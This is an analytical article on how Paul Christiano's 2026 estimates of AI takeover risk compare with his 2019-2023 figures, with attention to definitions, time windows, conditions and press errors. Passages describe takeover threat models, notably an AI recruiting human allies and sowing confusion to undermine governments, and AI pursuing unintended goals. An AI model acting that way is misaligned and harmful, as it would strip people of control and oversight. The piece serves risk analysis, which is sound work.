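# How Paul Christiano's November 2026 estimates of AI takeover risk compare with his earlier views

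## Who Paul Christiano is and what a takeover probability states

Paul Christiano is an American computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. He has given numerical estimates of the danger from advanced AI for years. On November 9, 2026, at the first of three public lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" and a material risk much sooner than that, as the Canadian journalist Paul Wells reported in *Driverless* (2026). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano now describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. It is hard to tell from Christiano's figures whether only the timing has changed, because he has given different numbers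 for different events, over different periods and on different assumptions.

### Career

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. There he helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of an AI system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they will prefer, and the system is trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes showing people clips of Atari games and simulated robots, each a second or two long, and teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human time. The paper cites earlier versions of the idea, which Christiano's team scaled up. Companies later used the method to turn raw language models into chatbots.

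He left to found the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on alignment theory and for a time also tested OpenAI and Anthropic models for dangerous capabilities. He told TIME that he left mainly to return to theory, though it mattered a little that several of his collaborators had just left to start Anthropic. In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Elizabeth Kelly was the institute's director at the time, though interviewers sometimes describe him as its head. He is still a senior technical adviser at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

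In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining it. In his government job he recuses himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He gave his November estimates on a podcast as a private citizen, as the host noted in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*.

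People pay attention to his estimates partly because of that record. His co-authors in 2017 included Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so his concerns about AI come from inside the field. The Dwarkesh Podcast's page for a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as the world's leading AI safety researcher. Podcast hosts have reason to praise their guests, but Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, also ranked him among the most respected and qualified people in the field.

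The larger reason is probably his earlier position. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to start the field and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long been far more pessimistic, and the two have argued in public for years, mainly about how suddenly AI would improve. *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) listed Christiano at 10–20%, below the roughly 30% it gave for the average person working in alignment and far below Yudkowsky's figure of more than 90%. Yudkowsky's side has not softened since. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, 2025) says that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Readers who were used to discounting such statements as a product of Yudkowsky's temperament found it harder to discount Christiano's.

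### The vocabulary

In Toronto, Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth the way humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, even a president, would have about as much hope as a private citizen fighting the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the transition or shortly after it, but a world in which everyone survives under AI rule would still count as a takeover.

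People use "doom" much more loosely. Some mean extinction, some mean takeover, and some mean any outcome that leaves humanity's future irreversibly worse, which could include a disaster that humans cause with AI's help. "P(doom)" means the probability of whichever of these the speaker has in mind.

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some stated level, and the choice of level matters a great deal. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) listed six things that people may be counting down to, including the first system with some particular ability, the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the death of every human being. In 2023 Christiano's preferred milestone was "powerful AI", meaning AI able to make human labour obsolete. By November 2026 he was talking mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than humans at almost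 everything.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having large effects on the world to far exceeding humans. "Fast" and "slow" describe how long this period lasts, not when it starts. For example, a person can expect a slow takeoff that begins next year or a fast one that begins in 2060.

The link between timelines and takeoff is AI R&D automation, in which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Once they do all of it, a better training method also yields better automated researchers, or more of them for the same money, and these can find the next improvement sooner. This feedback is weakened because good ideas get harder to find and because experiments need computing power, which better researchers do not by themselves provide. If the feedback is strong enough to overcome both, the result is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing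 improvement. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, described the evidence on this as very uncertain but thought the feedback might well be strong enough.

### Four things that fix what a risk number means

A figure such as "10% risk" means very little unless you know the event, the time window, the condition the speaker assumed, and how firmly the speaker holds the estimate.

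The most common problem is confusion about which event a probability refers to. When the researcher Ryan Greenblatt was asked for his P(doom) on a podcast from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, he said it would depend on how one defined it. The 2023 list that included both Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same problem, because at least one person on it had answered a different question, described there as "somewhat related". Christiano's wording also varies. His September 2026 figures were for "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", and his November figures were for a takeover. He very likely means the same thing by both, but a careful comparison requires checking.

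Journalists can unknowingly report a different event from the one a forecaster described. Wells subtitled his article "AI will probably kill most of us" and attributed this claim to Christiano. According to Wells's own transcript, Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the single most likely cause of death for most people in the room. A cause can be the most likely one with a probability well under 50%, as long as the remaining probability is divided among heart disease, cancer and other causes.

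The time window is easier to state, but people can leave it out just as easily. When Mowshowitz summarised the Toronto lectures, he reported a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers press ahead at full speed, and omitted Christiano's three-year window. An invented example shows how much this can matter. In 2020, a forecaster named Maria puts the chance that AI *ever* takes over at 20%. In 2026, she puts the chance that it takes over *within the next year* at 10%.

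Her two figures cover different periods, so the second does not halve the first and need not contradict it. She may still believe in 20% overall, with 10 points on the coming year and 10 on all the years after it. (If the year passes without a takeover, she should put the remaining risk at 10 in 90, or about 11%.) The arithmetic rules out only a one-year figure larger than the all-time figure she holds on the same day for the same event.

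But the two numbers could also reflect a very large change. Suppose that in 2020 Maria had spread her 20% evenly over the forty years to 2060, or half a percentage point per year. Her new figure for the coming year would then be about twenty times what she would have said in 2020, even if her total hadn't changed. Her total may also have risen. If she now sees a 10% risk in the next year and, should the world get through that, a further 20% risk afterwards, her all-time figure has risen to 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28%. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two published numbers alone. They would also have to know when, in 2020, she expected AI to become dangerous.

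Estimates also differ in what they assume. An all-things-considered estimate already allows for slowdowns, regulation and other responses, while a conditional estimate applies only if something else is true, such as development at full speed. Maria might put next year's risk at 16% if every company races and at 4% if governments step in. If she thinks the two equally likely, her overall estimate is the average, 10%. She can hold all three estimates at the same time. If she later loses some faith in governments and puts the chance of a race at 75%, her overall estimate rises to 13%, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

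The figures in Christiano's September statement were all-things-considered, whereas the "coin flip" that Wells reported from Toronto applied only if development continues as rapidly as possible. It would be a mistake, or at least premature, to treat the difference between them as a change of mind.

Retellings of Christiano's estimates usually make them sound firmer than he does. He described his September figures as a way of stating his beliefs and "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is", and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. In November he told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which is a choice between two orders of magnitude. If one compares by multiples, anything above roughly 3% is nearer to 10% than to 1%. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next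 year at about 10%*, presented this as a point estimate, although the article quoted his words accurately. Because his estimates are so rough, a move from 10% to 12% is noise, but a move from 1% to 10% probably reflects a real change in his view.

### Subjective probability

When an insurer says that a driver has a 5% chance of an accident this year, the figure comes from counting accidents among similar drivers. Nobody has a set of similar planets on which to count AI takeovers. Christiano's figures are subjective probabilities, which measure how strongly a person believes that something will happen. The usual way to give such a number a definite meaning is to compare it with a lottery. Someone who honestly holds a 10% probability should be indifferent between a prize that pays out if the event occurs and the same prize for drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten. (For takeover the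 comparison is a little strained, since the winner might not be around to collect.)

Subjective probabilities still have to fit together, as Maria's did, and they should change when evidence arrives. Over many forecasts, one can also check whether the things a person calls 10% likely happen about one time in ten. But one cannot check a single forecast of a rare event by waiting a year. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a takeover that year at 10% and another puts it at 1%, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. After a year without a takeover, the observer should still give the first forecaster a 48% chance of having been right (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99)). A 2027 without a takeover would therefore do little to show that Christiano had been wrong, and if a takeover did happen, the answer would come too late to be useful.

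A reader who learns that Christiano puts the probability at 10% learns that he considers takeover a serious near-term possibility and thinks precautions against it deserve a great deal of effort. How much the reader should change their own estimate depends on his reasons for the figure, how far his knowledge of the field bears on the question, and what the reader has already heard. Estimates from ten researchers who have read the same papers and talked to each other for a decade should count for less than ten independent estimates.

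Christiano's all-things-considered estimate includes a guess about what companies and governments will do, and he publishes it partly in the hope of changing what they do. If they respond by slowing down and no takeover follows, the estimate may still have been reasonable when he gave it.

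## The takeover probabilities he gave in September and November 2026

Christiano gave precise percentages that autumn only in September. His November statements are harder to use because he mostly spoke in words such as "high", and his most quoted figure, the coin flip, applied to a scenario he did not expect.

### The September footnote

In his statement of September 9, 2026, Christiano wrote that there was "a meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term". In a footnote to that sentence, he estimated the risk, all things considered, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. The footnote begins "If I had to quantify my uncertainty", so he seems to have been a little reluctant to give numbers.

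Both figures are for a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that leads to "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". On a strict reading, they exclude a takeover by AI systems that had improved at an ordinary pace. This probably makes no difference over one year, since it is hard to see how AI could become that dangerous so quickly without an acceleration, but it might matter a little over three. He did not define loss of control, but he added that if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence, "most people could die". He therefore treated mass death as a possible consequence of the event and not as part of it, and he made the same distinction in November.

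The two figures also show when he expected the danger to come. Of the 15 percentage points, 4 fall in the first year and 11 in the second and third. If there is no takeover in the first year, which he thought 96% likely, the remaining risk is 11 in 96, or about 11.5% over two years, which is roughly 6% a year. So in September he thought each of the later years somewhat more dangerous than the first, but not dramatically so. This fits his forecast in the same statement that full automation of AI research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

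### The Toronto lectures

Two months later Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series on AI safety hosted by the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. He spoke on the evenings of November 9 to 11, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026). He opened the first lecture by saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called "the most important sentence".

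He then defined takeover more carefully than he had in September, as a situation in which AI systems "call the shots" (as quoted by Wells) and nobody can stop them. Even if nobody died, he said, this would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

This definition doesn't require people to notice the takeover when it happens. On the second evening, Christiano said that an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and create confusion about what was going on. Gibbs (2026) reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* that a person on the street might then be unable to tell whether the AI had caused the trouble or a government or technology company was misusing it. A takeover might therefore be well under way before the public agreed that one had begun, which could make the forecast hard to score later.

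Christiano said it was hard to say how high "high" was, and he gave a figure for only one case. If people build AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can", he said, the chance of a takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip". That wording comes from Wilkins (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, which contains a serious misquotation elsewhere, but the end of the passage matches the shorter version in Dellinger (2026), *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*. Because Christiano specified the easiest way as well as the quickest, his estimate does not obviously apply to a company that moves very fast but still spends heavily on precautions.

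He also said that he did not expect this case to come about. He told the audience that companies like OpenAI are not going to build as fast as they can, and that he hopes governments will slow development too. But he added that "even with realistic policy responses, the risk remains exceptionally high". This was the closest he came in Toronto to an all-things-considered three-year estimate, but he gave no number. Dellinger joked that responsible companies might bring the odds down to something more like a dice roll. One in six would be 17%, but the comparison was Dellinger's and is not an estimate by Christiano.

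He was even vaguer about the nearer future. On Monday evening he spoke of "meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months", though he added that much of the three-year risk lay further out. Scott (2026) reported in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* that on Tuesday evening he said there was material risk "even within the next six to 18 months". A week later he was back to 6–12 months. The extra six months on Tuesday probably mean nothing, because he had not attached a probability to either window.

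The remark that drew the most headlines, that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, was a different kind of claim because Christiano set no time limit beyond the audience's lifetimes and did not make it conditional on a race. It also implies a rough minimum for the probability of dying in an AI accident. Suppose that heart disease, the first item on Dellinger's list of the top causes of death in the United States, would account for one in five of the deaths that AI does not cause. For AI to be the more likely cause, its share of all deaths would have to exceed a fifth of the remaining share, which means more than one in six, or about 17%.

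The corresponding takeover risk would be higher, since he allows that people may survive a takeover. If a takeover had a 50% chance of killing a given member of the audience, and AI killed people mainly through takeovers, his lifetime probability of a takeover would have to be at least a third. This estimate relies heavily on one line of a speech, and he may not have done this calculation. But the line is hard to reconcile with a belief that the danger would be over in three years and was 15% in total.

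### The podcast

On the podcast that Patel released on November 16, Christiano said that a hypothetical risk at some future point had turned into "a pretty severe risk even over the next 6-12 months". He confirmed to Patel that he meant the risk of AIs taking over or disempowering humanity. When Patel asked for a number, he said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought it would be "significantly more than a 10% risk" if developers went ahead without precautions that would slow them significantly.

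He did not describe the first of these figures as all-things-considered, although he had used that term for his September estimate. But he contrasted the figure with the full-speed case, so it must already include some chance that developers slow down.

He also said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if development stays on its current trajectory and nobody slows it. This forecast is about capability rather than takeover, but it helps bound the full-speed takeover risk. If a takeover within a year would nearly always require superintelligence, that risk cannot be much higher than a third. It should be somewhat lower, because humans might keep control of the system, and a superintelligence that arrived in the eleventh month would have only a few weeks left to take over. A risk of 15–25% would fit everything he said, but he did not give a figure for it.

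### How far he moved in two months

Laid out side by side, his statements differ in almost every respect that matters for a comparison.

| Date (2026) | Event | Window | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | 1 year | All things considered | 4% |
| September 9 | Same | 3 years | All things considered | 15% |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 3 years | None stated | "high risk" |
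| November 9 | AI takeover | 3 years | AI built as quickly and easily as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 3 years | Realistic policy responses | "exceptionally high" |
| November 9 | AI takeover | 6–12 months | None stated | "meaningful risk" |
| November 10 | AI takeover | 6–18 months | None stated | "material risk" |
| November 16 | AI takeover or disempowerment of humanity | 1 year | Apparently all things considered | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
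| November 16 | Same | 1 year | Full speed, no precautions that slow developers much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |
| November 16 | Superintelligence exists | 1 year | No slowdown | "maybe a 1/3 chance" |

The one-year estimates are the only ones Christiano gave as numbers on roughly the same terms in both months. If his November answer is read as a plain 10%, his estimate rose from 4% to 10%, and the odds of a takeover rose from 1:24 to 1:9, a factor of about 2.7. This is a large change for a single forecaster over ten weeks, but justifying it doesn't take overwhelming evidence. Suppose someone suspects that a coin has two heads. Each toss that lands heads doubles the odds that they are right, so two such tosses multiply the odds by four. To go from 4% to 10%, Christiano would have needed evidence stronger than one such toss but weaker than two.

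On the podcast, he said that the risk was more like 10% than 1%, which is not the same as estimating it at 10%. His September estimate of 4% also fits that description if one compares by ratio, since 4% is four times 1% but 10% is only 2.5 times 4%. By subtraction, 4% is closer to 1%, and the statement would imply an estimate above 5.5%. But people who choose between 1% and 10% are usually thinking in ratios, and in that sense he could have said the same thing on September 9 without contradicting his footnote. The podcast answer therefore does not prove by itself that he revised his estimate.

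The change of window does not explain much either. A year starting in mid-November excludes two months of autumn 2026 and includes two more months of autumn 2027. His September figures put slightly more risk in the later months, so the one-year risk would have risen from 4% to about 4.3% without any new information.

There are still fairly good reasons to think that his estimate did change. When Patel asked him for a number, he could have repeated his published figure of 4%. Someone who still believed 4% would more naturally have said "about 5%", or "a few per cent", than named 10% as the closer figure. He also told Patel that the situation had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks". Constantin reported that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, and to a finding on AI progress at Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates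 AI models. Much of this was new since the September statement.

However, he told the Toronto audience that the field's trajectory had been extremely alarming for three to six months. Much of that period fell before September 9, so he had presumably allowed for it when he wrote 4%. In November he was also speaking to an audience he wanted to persuade to act, whereas in September he had time to choose a number for a footnote. The best guess is probably that his one-year estimate rose to between 6% and 10%, though the case for a real increase rests more on the context than on the figure he gave.

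The three-year estimates are harder to compare, and readers are most likely to get this comparison wrong. September's 15% is Christiano's overall estimate, while November's 50% applies only if development goes at full speed, so he could have held both views on the same day. Suppose that he gave a one-in-six chance to development at full speed, with a 50% risk of takeover in that case, and put the risk at 8% in all other cases. His overall estimate would then be (1/6 × 50%) + (5/6 × 8%) = 15%. Dellinger labelled both figures correctly but printed them within a few lines of each other, so a hurried reader could conclude that Christiano's estimate had more than tripled.

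The two figures would conflict only if he thought companies were more than 30% likely to build at full speed, because that case alone would then add more than 15 percentage points to his overall estimate. He told the Toronto audience that he did not expect companies to build as fast as they can, so a probability below 30% is quite believable.

His remark about realistic policy responses is, if anything, better evidence of an increase than the coin flip. In the example above, the risk with some slowing is 8%. It would be strained to call that risk "exceptionally high" just after contrasting it with a coin flip, although an 8% chance of permanently losing the planet is exceptionally high by the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

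An all-things-considered three-year figure from November would settle the matter, but Christiano does not appear to have given one. He had a natural opportunity later that month, when Anderson Cooper of CNN interviewed him. Hopkins (2026) recounted the interview in a personal newsletter, under the title *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim*. Cooper began by reading Christiano's Toronto words back to him, including those about a high risk within three years, and Christiano stood by them. Hopkins's account contains no new percentage, though it is written in the style of a murder mystery and so is not an ideal record.

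Christiano's three-year estimate for November therefore has to be inferred. If his one-year estimate rose to 10%, the odds grew by a factor of 2.7, and the same increase in the three-year odds would take 15% to about 32%. But he may instead have moved some of the risk forward in time without adding as much to the total, in which case 10% for one year might go with 20% for three. If his one-year estimate did not change at all, his three-year estimate may still be 15%. The coin flip is probably an upper limit, since he offered it as the result of building AI in the fastest and easiest way. The plausible range is about 15% to a little under 50%, which is too wide to show how far he moved.

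### Errors in the press

The worst mistake in the coverage was in Wilkins's article for Futurism, which attributed to Christiano a view that Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, had posted on X. Shlegeris wrote that there was "maybe 20 percent" probability that AI would prevent people from going about life normally within a year, "because you are dead or enslaved" or because of collateral damage.

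Dellinger had quoted that post near the end of the Gizmodo article on Christiano's lecture and credited it to Shlegeris. Wilkins cited the Gizmodo article but put Shlegeris's sentence inside the same quotation marks as Christiano's genuine remark about policy responses, most likely after losing track of whom Dellinger was quoting. The Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал then repeated the false attribution in *Член ради директорів OpenAI каже, що вже за рік ми можемо опинитися* (2026), published on November 17.

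Anyone who takes the quotation as genuine would wrongly conclude that Christiano put the one-year risk at 20% in Toronto and then halved it within a week. Shlegeris was also estimating a broader event than takeover. He included cases in which someone releases a bioweapon or a major war breaks out because of AI misalignment, and humans might remain in control after either.

Wilkins also changed two of Christiano's time windows. Wilkins shortened the three-year coin flip to one "over the next year or so". Christiano's remark about AI accidents concerned how the people in the room would eventually die, but Wilkins turned it into a prediction that such accidents would be the most likely cause of death within months.

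Other journalists made subtler changes. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reported that the estimate of about 50% was conditional, but gave the condition as AI companies failing to take "proactive steps". That is looser than Christiano's condition, which was that companies build AI in the fastest and easiest way. A company could take several proactive steps and still move too fast for safety. The article also gave the one-year risk as 10%, but Christiano had said only that it was closer to 10% than to 1%.

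Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, wrote that Christiano had suggested that AI "may try to take over" within three years. That wording includes failed attempts. Someone could easily think an attempt much more likely than a success, or that a failed attempt would frighten governments into preventing a later one. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, avoided this problem by quoting the "high risk" sentence verbatim, but did not mention the coin flip, so readers of that article would have no figure to go with it.

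Reporters also disagreed about the day Christiano began lecturing. According to the AI Safety Foundation's *Watch live* (2026), the first lecture was on Monday, November 9, at 6 p.m. Wells gave Monday in the body of the article and Tuesday in the subtitle, and Gibbs also gave Tuesday. A photo caption in Newsweek dated the lectures October 11, presumably a mistake for November 11, and EconoTimes gave November 13 as their last day.

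## The takeover and doom probabilities he gave from 2019 to 2023

Christiano gave his most detailed early estimates in late April 2023, in a short post called *My views on "doom"*. People had misinterpreted a few numbers he had recently quoted on a podcast, so he tried to answer several versions of the question of how likely a really bad outcome from AI is. His answers ranged from 20% to 46%, depending on what counted as really bad.

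### The April 2023 post

Christiano gave three total probabilities and broke each into parts. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduces all the numbers and collects readers' attempts to diagram them.

| Outcome | Total | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems don't, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows some day |
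| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as a more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover. 9%: mass death without a takeover. 15%: some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

The totals overlap, so they can't be added together. Every takeover counts towards the 46%, whether or not anyone dies, and takeovers that kill most people count towards all three totals. If the possible futures are sorted into groups that don't overlap, he gave about 11% to a takeover in which most people die, 11% to a takeover in which most survive, 9% to mass death without a takeover, and 15% to a future that people ruin in some other way. That leaves 54% for everything else. Most people are still alive in more than half of the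 bad futures (26 points out of 46).

The 20% figure is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to know whether they will survive the arrival of powerful AI, while the 46% figure matters more to someone concerned with humanity's long-term future. Even people who followed Christiano's work closely had confused the two. One reader, who put the probability of the broadest outcome at 80–90%, replied that they had thought Christiano's figure for it was closer to 20% than to 50%.

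Another reader noticed that the 11% covers only the ten years after powerful AI, while the 22% has no time limit. Strictly, then, dividing the first by the second doesn't show that half of takeovers would kill most people. Christiano answered that nearly all the takeover risk fell within those ten years anyway, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two. Half is therefore a fair reading of his estimates. He thought people might survive a takeover mainly because AI systems might care about humans a small amount, which could be enough if keeping humans alive took few resources.

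The ten years begin when somebody builds powerful AI, and he gave no date for that. His timelines in 2023 were fairly long, at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, so most of the risk in the post was still far off.

He told a reader who asked that all of these were all-things-considered estimates. If nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the risk from systems that humans build at about 50% instead of 15%, so he was counting on people's efforts to remove roughly 70% of it. If nobody ever made such an effort, even with later generations of AI, he put the eventual risk at perhaps 80–90%. But he doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, because a company that wants its product to work will do some of the necessary work even if no policy requires it.

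He warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He wrote that they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having learned anything new. That might be precise enough to distinguish 20% from 46%, but certainly not his 20% for mass death from his 22% for takeover, so the figures don't show that he thought takeover was more likely. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job. He didn't recommend deferring to it, and still less to the others.

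### What he said in interviews

On August 13, 2019, while still at OpenAI, Christiano told the research group AI Impacts that "our failure to align AI" made the future about 10% worse in expectation (*Conversation with Paul Christiano*). This figure is an expected loss of value, not the probability of an event, so it could reflect a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half of the future's value. He said that he had made the number up, that the true figure was below 50%, and that it would be above 10% if AI arrived soon.

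The 2019 estimate was also narrow, covering only cases in which people tried to build an AI that would do what they wanted but got one that wasn't trying to. He left out most other worries about AI, including the possibility that a well-behaved AI might one day build a badly behaved one, which he regarded as the AI's problem to solve. The 7% in his 2023 post is his estimate for that possibility.

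He needed the number only for a rough calculation of whether alignment was worth working on. If a good understanding of the problem could cut the loss from 10% to 5%, and one extra researcher could contribute a thousandth of that, the researcher would save 1/20,000 of the future's value. He called this "a good deal", and it would still be a good deal if the 10% were wrong by a factor of three.

In an interview with Filan (2021), the host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano raised the figure slightly, to 10% or 20%. He said that this did not assume alignment had failed, and that the loss would be close to 100% if people messed up alignment as badly as possible. On that view, a 10–20% loss implies a somewhat higher chance that alignment fails, since some failures would be only partial.

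His estimates for this narrow problem changed little in four years, from about 10% in 2019 to 10–20% in 2021 and 15% in 2023, although the 2023 figure is a probability of takeover and the earlier two are losses of value. He may have seen little evidence to change his mind, but he also told AI Impacts that he sometimes anchored on numbers he had given before, which makes the similarity weaker evidence of a settled view.

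The podcast estimates come from Bankless' *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), dated April 22, a few days before the post. In the episode listing, the segment "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" takes up about two minutes of a nearly two-hour conversation. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) quotes him as putting the chance of a takeover with "many, most humans dead" at 10 to 20%. He also said his overall estimate was closer to even odds of doom "shortly after" AI reaches human level.

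Judging by the post, the 10–20% matches either the 11% for takeovers that kill most people or, more loosely, the 22% for all takeovers. The 50-50 matches the 46%, since the difference is far smaller than the amount his estimates vary from day to day.

Christiano counted many disasters as AI doom even if AI systems wouldn't cause them, because they would arrive so soon after AI that they "may feel like AI problems". The Independent quoted him saying on the podcast that he imagined it would take about a year to go from AI that is "a pretty big deal" to much faster change. He had explained to Filan at more length that if a century of change happens in a few years and ends in a nuclear war, people who live through it will blame AI, much as one could call nuclear war a risk of the industrial revolution. He thought this was a reasonable way to count. But a large part of the 50% depends on this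 choice, and someone who counts wars and dystopias separately could agree with Christiano about everything that will happen and still give a P(doom) of 22%.

This also affects how he ranks against other people. On the March 2023 list from Astral Codex Ten, his 10–20% put him well above the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2%) and the median machine learning researcher (5–10%), but below the forecaster Eli Lifland (35%). The 46% he published the following month would have put him above Lifland.

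### How the estimates became "50%"

The press mostly used the larger number, 50%. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023), whose headline ends with the word "doom", appeared on May 3, after Christiano had published the post meant to clear up the confusion. Bove's article came out the same day with the 10–20% figure in its headline, which was a better choice because the headline also stated the event. The Independent gave the 50/50 figure just after reporting that he saw a significant chance of AI destroying humanity, so its readers could easily have taken 50% as his estimate of extinction.

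When Christiano joined the US government in April 2024, SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called him an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline and opened by saying he had "once predicted" a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. The first paragraph omitted his 10–20% estimate and the fact that the 50% applied to a period after an AI milestone that nobody had reached. The article quoted both podcast estimates further down, with the words "shortly after" and "human level" intact.

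The 50% figure in the headlines was fair, since Christiano had said it himself and it is close to 46%. But the word "doom" was a problem, because if readers took it to mean that most people die, 50% was two and a half times his estimate.

Besides the number, people objected to his appointment because of his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. A month earlier, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* had reported, citing two anonymous sources, that staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign, saying they worried these ties could compromise the institute's objectivity.

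By September 2026 Christiano was being caricatured as an optimist instead. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually "and be made safe". Its headline also gave the wrong employer for him. In 2023 he did think people would probably avoid a takeover, but he put the chance of losing control of the world at 22%, which few people would call a belief that AI will be made safe.

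### Why he was not more worried

Christiano made the case for his moderate position most fully in the 2019 conversation. He began with a low prior because people who build an AI will presumably try to make it do what they want, and because very few problems can reduce the future's value by a tenth. If a hundred problems each took 10% of whatever value remained, only about one part in 38,000 would be left. This is a reason to ask for good evidence before accepting that any particular problem is so bad, but not a strong one, because AI could be one of these problems even if there can't be many. It also assumes that the future has plenty of value left to lose, which a committed pessimist denies.

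His main argument was that there were several "saving throws", or separate chances to avoid disaster. The problem might not exist. If it did exist, developers might cope with it just by trying, or researchers might solve it on paper in advance. If those efforts failed, people might choose not to build systems that would destroy everything they value. He gave less weight to a further argument, that even an unaligned AI was "probably not that bad".

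He gave rough odds for two of these. He thought it about two to one that a non-trivial problem existed, and he saw at least a one-in-three chance of a complete solution on paper. If the two were independent, they would already reduce the risk to 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. The remaining saving throws would then have to work roughly three times in four to bring it down to 10%. (He did not do this calculation, but it shows that his 10% didn't require great confidence in any one of them.)

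They are not independent, as he pointed out, because a civilization too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build the dangerous system anyway. But partial successes can add up, so a half-finished theory might be enough if the problem is fairly mild and developers are fairly careful.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, thought most of these saving throws would fail. By Christiano's account, they gave a solution on paper almost no chance. They also argued that doing something right is much harder than just doing it, especially in a large organisation where everything is chaotic and every extra step is another chance to fail. I think this is the best argument against relying on the saving throws, because the same chaos would weaken several of them at once.

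Christiano and MIRI's researchers disagreed more deeply about what to conclude from a lack of progress. The researchers had looked for ways to align AI, found none that satisfied them, and concluded that the problem had a central difficulty that Christiano's proposals moved elsewhere without solving. Christiano thought they had tested too few candidate solutions to know this. In his experience, researchers often make no progress on a problem at first and then solve it after ten years of effort. He also distrusted the argument that safe AI is hard to find because it is a tiny part of a huge space of possible programs, since the same is true of programs that do your taxes, and people manage to write those.

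Christiano and MIRI's researchers also drew different lessons from evolution. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet it produced humans, who have other goals and use contraception. MIRI took this as a warning that training an AI for one goal may produce an AI that pursues another. Christiano answered that people might well succeed if they tried to breed a docile, friendly animal slightly smarter than humans. MIRI's researchers doubted that the friendliness would survive a radical increase in intelligence. Christiano didn't see why it had to, since the first such animal could help breed the next.

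This seems too quick to me, because the plan works only if each generation is friendly enough to help honestly with the next, and in 2023 he himself put the chance of a takeover at one of those later steps at 7%. But it shows why he found the pessimists overconfident. When a reader of the 2023 post said that doom was at least 95% likely without an effective response, Christiano replied that someone confident that the problem was real and hard to fix might reasonably double his takeover probabilities. Doubling them gives 44%, still less than half of Yudkowsky's figure.

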